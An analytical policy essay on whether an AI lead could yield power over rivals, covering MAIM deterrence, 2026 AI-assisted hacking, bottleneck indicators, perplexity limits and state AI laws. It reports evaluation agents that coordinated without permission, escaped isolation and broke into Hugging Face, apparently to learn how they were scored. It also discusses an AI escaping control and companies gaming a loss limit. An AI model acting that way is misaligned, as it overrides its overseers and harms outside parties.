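All of this could happen even if the leader were incapable of domination. Aschenbrenner's prediction could be wrong and still help to start a war if Chinese or Russian leaders believed it. Better security also has a drawback. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if AI projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

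In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival might never see a step that clearly justifies an attack. Data centres may be hidden, and their owners can rebuild them. Retaliation threats can also deter the saboteur. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a much more immediate risk of nuclear war.

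In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM is pre-emption and should not be judged as retaliation. Sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner never learns who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison shows that states do attack technologies they fear, but Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, while the United States and China could.

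Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted AI research. This is clearer than "AGI", but laboratories are likely to approach it gradually. METR already attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, although people still direct the work. A foreign intelligence service would have to tell whether those people were making the decisions or only approving the AI's.

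*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, points out that the scheme depends on there being some level of AI progress that rivals can detect and stop before anyone builds systems smarter than people. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that rivals can observe progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, and superintelligence, and that inspections could make progress easier to see. But some critics think the recursion might take only days or weeks to reach superintelligence.

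Another objection is that the leader loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would at least force the leader to spend resources on protection and might push it towards less alarming methods. This benefit is much smaller than preventing superintelligence, but it is more credible that the threat would achieve it.

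MAIM is more convincing as an account of a real danger than of a stable arrangement. The first attacks would probably be secret, since secret attacks take the fewest resources and governments can deny them. A rival that is behind might steal model weights before it tries to destroy anything, because theft narrows the gap without causing damage. The danger of war would be greatest if theft and hacking stopped working just as that rival became convinced it was about to lose.

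### What hackers, codebreakers and bombers achieved in 2026

AI has already produced some military and intelligence capabilities. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, Google DeepMind's AI agents and human experts took only weeks to find two weaknesses in an old form of encryption. One is a way around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk.

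This is an advance in codebreaking, but standards bodies had told users more than a decade earlier to abandon keys of that length. To be decisive, an advance would have to break the encryption that a rival's armed forces currently use, and do so secretly, because a rival that found out would change its codes. The side that broke the codes would also need forces that could exploit the information. In May 1941 decoded German messages warned the British commander on Crete of the airborne invasion, but he still lost the island.

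Cyberattacks also increased sharply. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), and many probably involved AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise from September. But according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre thinks the attacks were merely faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, so their success is evidence that the capability has spread and that no one has a monopoly on it.

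To disarm a rival, a state would have to get into the particular systems the rival's forces depend on, stay there unnoticed, disable all of them at the same moment, and keep them disabled until its own forces had finished. The attacks of 2026 show that AI helps people break in, but they provide little evidence about the later steps, which would bring domination.

The American war on Iran tested AI targeting with much larger forces. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. AI tools combined intelligence, helped prioritize targets and put together groups of strikes. Yet Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that air power failed again even with AI's help. AI can help a force hit more targets without making the enemy's government give in. Iran is far weaker than China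 and has no nuclear weapons, so the result is reason to doubt that faster targeting alone could dominate a major power. It is weaker evidence about a future superintelligence, which might do much more than plan air strikes.

### If a company or an AI system is ahead

A company with the best AI would face its own government before any foreign one. It has no army, and its home state controls the police and can cut off electricity to its data centres. To dominate anyone, the company would have to acquire weapons secretly or gain control of the state's. Nuclear deterrence would hardly affect the company's conflict with its own government, since no government is likely to threaten its own cities, but it would matter as soon as the company tried to coerce another country. Foreign governments would probably treat the company's project as its home state's and threaten that state in return.

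The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that the government currently has more power than the AI company. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model without guardrails, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about mass surveillance at home and weapons that choose whom to kill. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation. A company can refuse to supply a capability and fight the government in court, but it is far from able to disarm the government.

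An AI system acting for itself would change more of the steps. It has no cities to protect, so threats of retaliation would work only if they endangered something it needed, such as data centres, power stations or the people who maintain them. It might not need to break into a rival's forces if several countries had already installed copies of it. But it would need robots or human helpers to do anything physical, and every government would have a reason to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a country's allies would worry about a project that might escape control.

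The copies would also have to work together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. These agents coordinated without permission, but copies taking on a state would have to keep a common purpose for far longer, against opponents who could switch off their machines.

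## How to detect a change in the binding factor early enough

Turning an AI lead into power over rivals takes months or years, because it requires building power stations, retraining staff or manufacturing interceptors. Governments can use that time only if they know which input is limiting each side, and that input changes. In 2023, a government that wanted more AI computing would have done best to help manufacturers package chips. By late 2025, it might have achieved more by speeding up grid connections.

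Analysts need *indicators* to follow such changes. These are observable quantities chosen in advance because a shift in them would show that the binding factor is changing. Analysts also need enough *warning time*, which is the time between detecting a change and when it takes effect.

### Choosing what to watch

An analyst should first write down rival explanations and work out where their predictions differ. For example, if a country's AI companies are growing more slowly than expected, they may be short of chips or power, or their customers may be slow to adopt AI.

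| | Chips are short | Power is short | Customers are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a chip already running | rises | rises | falls |
| New chips waiting in warehouses | few | many | many |
| Price of a site with a grid connection | steady or falling | rises | steady or falling |

No single row separates all three explanations, but chip rents and site prices together do. High chip rents alone could reflect a shortage of either chips or power, because a power shortage makes chips that are already plugged in more valuable.

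The analyst then sets thresholds before the data arrive. For example, the government might agree to treat power as the binding factor if more than a tenth of delivered chips wait over three months for electricity. Without a figure agreed in advance, officials can explain away each bad number. Finally, the analyst compares the warning time with the time the government needs to respond.

The most direct evidence is whether adding more of an input still raises output. In the first section, sᵢ was the percentage by which output rises when input i rises by 1%. Suppose one company gets 20% more power and completes 18% more computing work, while a similar company gets 20% more chips and completes 2% more. Then sᵢ is roughly 0.9 for power and 0.1 for chips, so power is the binding factor. In practice, the two effects are rarely this easy to separate, because a company that gets more power has usually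 also bought chips to use it.

The price firms pay to avoid a shortage is easier to observe. If a company generates its own electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour when the grid would charge 8, it pays about $350 million a year extra for a gigawatt site. Getting power a year earlier must be worth at least that much to the company.

| Factor | Prices and payments | Queues and idle equipment | What more of it would do if it binds |
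|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | high rents; smugglers' markups | powered halls stand empty | let firms train or run more models |
| Packaging and memory | memory prices outpace those of logic | finished logic waits for other parts | raise output of finished chips |
| Power | premiums for on-site generation | chips sit in warehouses | bring idle chips into use |
| Data | rising fees to data vendors | developers reuse the same text many times | improve a model without more compute |
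| Researchers | rising pay | research chips sit idle | produce more results from the same chips |
| Institutions | heavy discounts bring few new users | staff ignore paid-for licences | raise use more than a better model would |

Each country and each activity needs its own version of this table, since China can be short of chips while the United States is short of power. Waiting lists are the least reliable signal, because buyers who expect a shortage place orders with several suppliers and cancel the extras later.

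### When will power run short?

Suppose a country's AI chips need 8 GW and their needs double every year. The power available for them is 20 GW and grows by 25% a year. If D is the power the chips need, S is the supply, and g_D and g_S are the factors by which each grows in a year, they meet after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g_D/g_S)

years. Here that is ln 2.5 / ln 1.6, or about 1.95 years. If the chips' needs triple every year instead, power binds after about 1.05 years.

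Work on a law that takes 18 months to pass and carry out would have to start within about five months in the first case, and should have started about five months ago in the second. Yet in both cases the chips use only 40% of the available power today, and most officials would see no shortage.

A government can use the same formula to set a threshold in advance. If it needs L years to respond, it should start when the chips' share of the available power reaches (g_S/g_D)^L.

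| Time the government needs | Start when chips use this share, if their needs double yearly | If their needs triple yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 49% | 27% |
| 3 years | 24% | 7% |

If the law only gives companies permission to build, the three-year row is more realistic, because construction would take perhaps another 18 months. The government in the example would then be late even if demand only doubled.

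Errors in the growth rate matter more here than errors in the starting figures. If the available power were really 16 or 24 GW, the crossing would move by five or six months, whereas mistaking a tripling of chip deliveries for a doubling would move it by eleven months. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend more on measuring how fast chip deliveries are growing than on counting power stations exactly.

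Growth may not be smooth. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models AI as a set of inputs that each take a different time to expand. When one input runs short, investment in it increases, and growth resumes until another runs short. A country with plenty of chips can expand quickly for some time, then find that it has too little electricity or cooling water to use them. Rivals may also cause a shortage deliberately. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones, which no trend line would have predicted.

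### How much to trust an alarm

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the binding factor will change within a year. An indicator gives the alarm in 80% of cases where a change is coming and in 10% of cases where it is not. If the alarm sounds, the chance that a change is really coming is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

so one alarm in three is false. If a second indicator with the same accuracy also sounds, the chance rises to 94%. If the second stays quiet, it falls to about 31%.

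The 94% figure holds only if the two indicators are independent. If a newspaper reports a chip shortage and a minister repeats the claim, both may have got it from the same chipmaker, in which case the minister's statement adds no evidence. Warehouse inspections and rental prices are a better pair because different people produce them for different reasons.

Waiting for both alarms also means missing more real changes. Each indicator catches 80% of them, but both sound in only 64%. A government can reduce this problem by matching its response to the evidence. After one alarm, it could survey sites, draft permits and reserve places in the queue for transformers, all of which it can undo cheaply. It could save subsidies and emergency powers for the second alarm. In general, a response is worthwhile if the chance of a real change, multiplied by the loss that acting now would prevent, exceeds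 the cost of the response.

Even a fairly accurate indicator is likely to give a false alarm if people check it often. If each quarterly check is independent and has a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years without a real change is 72%.

### Feedback before milestones

Sytsma advises governments to watch the strength of feedback rather than milestones, such as the first model to pass a famous test, because a lead that copying will erode can look the same at first as one that will keep growing. The RAND report suggests tracking how fast deployment is expanding, how much of their income countries reinvest in hardware, and how much AI improves through use. Sytsma also wants governments to prepare a separate response to each kind of feedback, since export controls might stop one and hardly affect another.

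The advice is sensible but hard to follow if an analyst looks only at the size of the gap. Suppose the leader's technological advantage rises from 0.20 to 0.24 in a year on the logarithmic scale of Sytsma's model. The advantage could be starting to compound at 20% a year, or the leader could have a constant edge that adds 0.04 every year.

| Years after the first measurement | Compounding gap | Constant edge |
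|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.60 |

After two years, the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's differs by less than 1% between the two cases. No existing measure of AI is that precise. By the time the difference is obvious, the follower has lost the years in which acting would have helped most. Sytsma warns that waiting for certainty is itself a strategic choice, which does more harm the longer it lasts.

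Measuring what produces the gap should give earlier warning. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The amount of research done by AI is directly relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development. The division of compute could indicate what a company thinks its binding factor is. If a company moves chips from serving paying customers to research, it presumably expects the extra experiments to be worth more than the lost sales.

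A break in a trend can also be a sign of feedback, but analysts usually see it late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, using scores from as late as November 2025. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows a similar but smaller acceleration from October 2024, so anyone relying on it would have dated the change six months later. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

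### Four bottlenecks since 2022

Researchers can use public statements by industry leaders to test how early anyone noticed past changes in the binding factor. However, the leaders may have known about a change before they mentioned it publicly.

| Input | Prominent public warning | Early American response |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sam Altman of OpenAI, May 2023 | factory subsidies and export controls, August and October 2022 |
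| Packaging | Mark Liu, chairman of TSMC, September 2023 | $3 billion programme, November 2023; $1.4 billion in final awards, January 2025 |
| Memory | SK Hynix, May 2024 | export controls on high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 |
| Power | Elon Musk, early 2024 | order opening federal sites to data centres, January 2025 |

The first row shows less foresight than it appears to, because Congress passed the subsidies mainly in response to an earlier shortage of chips for cars and other goods and to US dependence on Taiwan. Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would be glad if people used its products less.

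Four months later, Liu said the real shortage was in TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging. The company could meet only about 80% of its customers' demand and expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months. The American government quickly announced a packaging programme, within three months, but didn't finalise the main awards until the 18 months were nearly over. The money could therefore do little about that shortage, though it may help with a future one.

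SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said in May 2024 that it had sold out for 2024 and almost sold out for 2025. The US government responded seven months later by stopping China from buying such memory, which shows that a bottleneck can be useful to a government that controls it. Making more of the memory for American customers took longer, with SK Hynix planning to open a federally subsidized plant in Indiana in 2028.

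Musk predicted at a conference in early 2024 that transformers and then electricity would run short next, and that by 2025 companies would be unable to find enough power for all their chips. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Idle chips are much stronger evidence than a forecast, but they appeared more than a year and a half after Musk's warning, and a government that had waited for them would have had no warning time.

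The most expensive false alarm came in January 2025. Many investors concluded from DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model that leading AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. But Nvidia's sales kept rising. DeepSeek had shown that a good model could be cheaper to train, which was little evidence of how many chips the whole industry would want once AI became cheaper.

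Industry leaders were therefore mostly right, and early enough to be useful if the response took less than a year. They also had a financial interest in what they said, since TSMC sells packaging, Musk sells batteries, and buyers of chips gain if the government subsidises their suppliers. "Chips" was too broad a category. In September 2023, another factory for logic chips would have added little, because TSMC could not package all the chips it could already make.

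### Why governments ignore warnings

Intelligence analysts have studied a similar problem since Pearl Harbor. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades watching for signs of Soviet-bloc attacks, recommended listing what an enemy would have to do before a war, such as moving fuel and hospital supplies, and then looking for those steps. *Anticipating Surprise*, her handbook on the subject, was written in the early 1970s as a classified text and published in 2002. Her method also suits AI, because a country planning a huge expansion has to order turbines and memory years ahead.

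Grabo insisted that warning does not exist until policymakers have received it and know that they have been warned. By that standard, a sentence about transformer delivery times on page 40 of a report would not count as warning. She also argued that the majority view among analysts is not a reliable guide, because the few who have studied the details may see a change long before their colleagues do.

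The political scientist Richard Betts placed more of the blame on the people who receive warnings. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that the worst intelligence failures most often came from leaders who did not act on the information they had, and seldom from a lack of it. Evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders fit it to what they already believe, and responding is expensive. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no war came. When Egypt's army gathered at the Suez Canal that autumn, Israeli intelligence judged that it was probably another exercise, and Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise.

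Betts doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies could abolish such failures, since anything that makes analysts quicker to raise an alarm also produces more false alarms. The same trade-off applies to AI bottlenecks, but they are in some ways an easier case than surprise attacks. A power shortage develops over years, nobody can hide a gigawatt of turbines for long, and a mistaken response leaves the country with spare electricity rather than a mobilised army on its border. Ministers could also agree in advance that a particular reading will trigger a particular action. They could still call it off, but they would have to explain why, which would make it harder to do nothing.

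Changes inside AI laboratories are much harder to see, and there the comparison with surprise attack is closer.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures revealed

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that would normally be secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, or how badly they predict text. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is

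loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders learned of the change nine months after it began. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the reluctance to publish by saying that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

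That delay could have used up all the warning time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. At the old rate, the loss would take about 33 to 44 months to fall from 0.76 to that range. At the new rate, it takes five or six months. A government relying on the old trend would have thought it had ample time for a law that takes 18 months, but at the new rate the law would arrive about a year late.

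The bend may be less sharp than it looks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. The new slope also depends mostly on a few recent models. The blog's author doubts that the bend is an artefact and thinks the figures add to the evidence that progress is accelerating.

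### Would a limit on perplexity work?

Pachocki wants to use the measure to set limits as well as for tracking. Developers would agree on the limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits of this kind on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up.

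Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

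| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

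OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while its models improved enormously through reinforcement learning and reasoning. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving quickly again, so the main source of progress has changed twice in under four years. This is strong evidence against relying on loss alone, because an accurate indicator can stop being useful. Someone who watched only loss would have missed the first change, though they would have needed to keep tracking it to detect the second.

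Pachocki acknowledged the gap outside pretraining and three other difficulties: companies' figures are hard to compare, a given loss does not correspond to any particular danger, and nobody knows how low loss can go. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could make the figures comparable by testing every company's models on a shared dataset. They worry more about cheating. For example, a company could train a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they might struggle to tell whether a change in how the model divides text into tokens was cheating or ordinary research.

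Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If someone stole these methods, or the limit lapsed, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay would give more time and the companies could add further limits later. Pachocki did not say who that third party would be.

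Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research, all checked by auditors inside the companies. This list is better for detecting a change in the binding factor, because progress from any source should show up in the capability score. But scores depend on which tests go into them, and developers tune their models to tests they know. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that how much of model development AI does, and how well people can monitor these systems, deserve at least as much attention as performance.

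### What current laws measure

State laws still define frontier models by training compute. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this threshold would have accounted for the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit would have missed. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. Smaller ones only have to produce a less demanding transparency report, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

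New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version identified large developers by their compute spending and also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Legislators dropped both provisions and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

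Amending New York's law to match California's makes compliance simpler, but it removed the distillation clause, the only part of either law aimed at abilities that spread by copying. The original New York law would have covered a company that distilled a frontier model with a hundredth of the usual compute, but the amended law does not.

The training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs may already be too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He added that the Hugging Face break-in had fallen outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects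 the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

A lower threshold would help temporarily. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each reduction would cover more small developers and harmless models.

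Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls McCandlish's disclosure bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large chip clusters. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 3,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three months. They would need roughly 5 MW, far less than the sites that satellites can easily spot. A commenter cautioned that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

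Auditors could notice changes that a fixed number doesn't capture. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from a law firm, describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Voluntary federal commitments are due sooner. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. How much these auditors can detect will depend on whether they see research and compute data or only check that a company has followed its own procedures.

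| Rule or proposal | What it watches | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, model threshold | training compute | better algorithms; distillation |
| California and New York, fullest duties | revenue as well as compute | a state-funded laboratory, or a company that keeps its best model for itself |
| OpenAI's proposed limit | pretraining loss, with other measures | progress through reinforcement learning |
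| Illinois and federal audits | developers' practices | audits too narrow or too infrequent |

California's legislators anticipated part of this in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. But passing another law takes time, and in the example above, it would have to be finished by about the time Illinois's first audits begin.

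These laws were also designed to prevent catastrophes, not to show which country is gaining a lasting advantage. None of their thresholds would detect a surplus of Chinese electricity, a shortage of memory, or an army that had learned to use an ordinary model unusually well. A government that wants warning of those changes has to collect prices, delivery times and records of use outside these laws, and assign someone to compare them with what rivals are doing. The American office most experienced in this work has lost much of its standing just as more evidence is becoming available.
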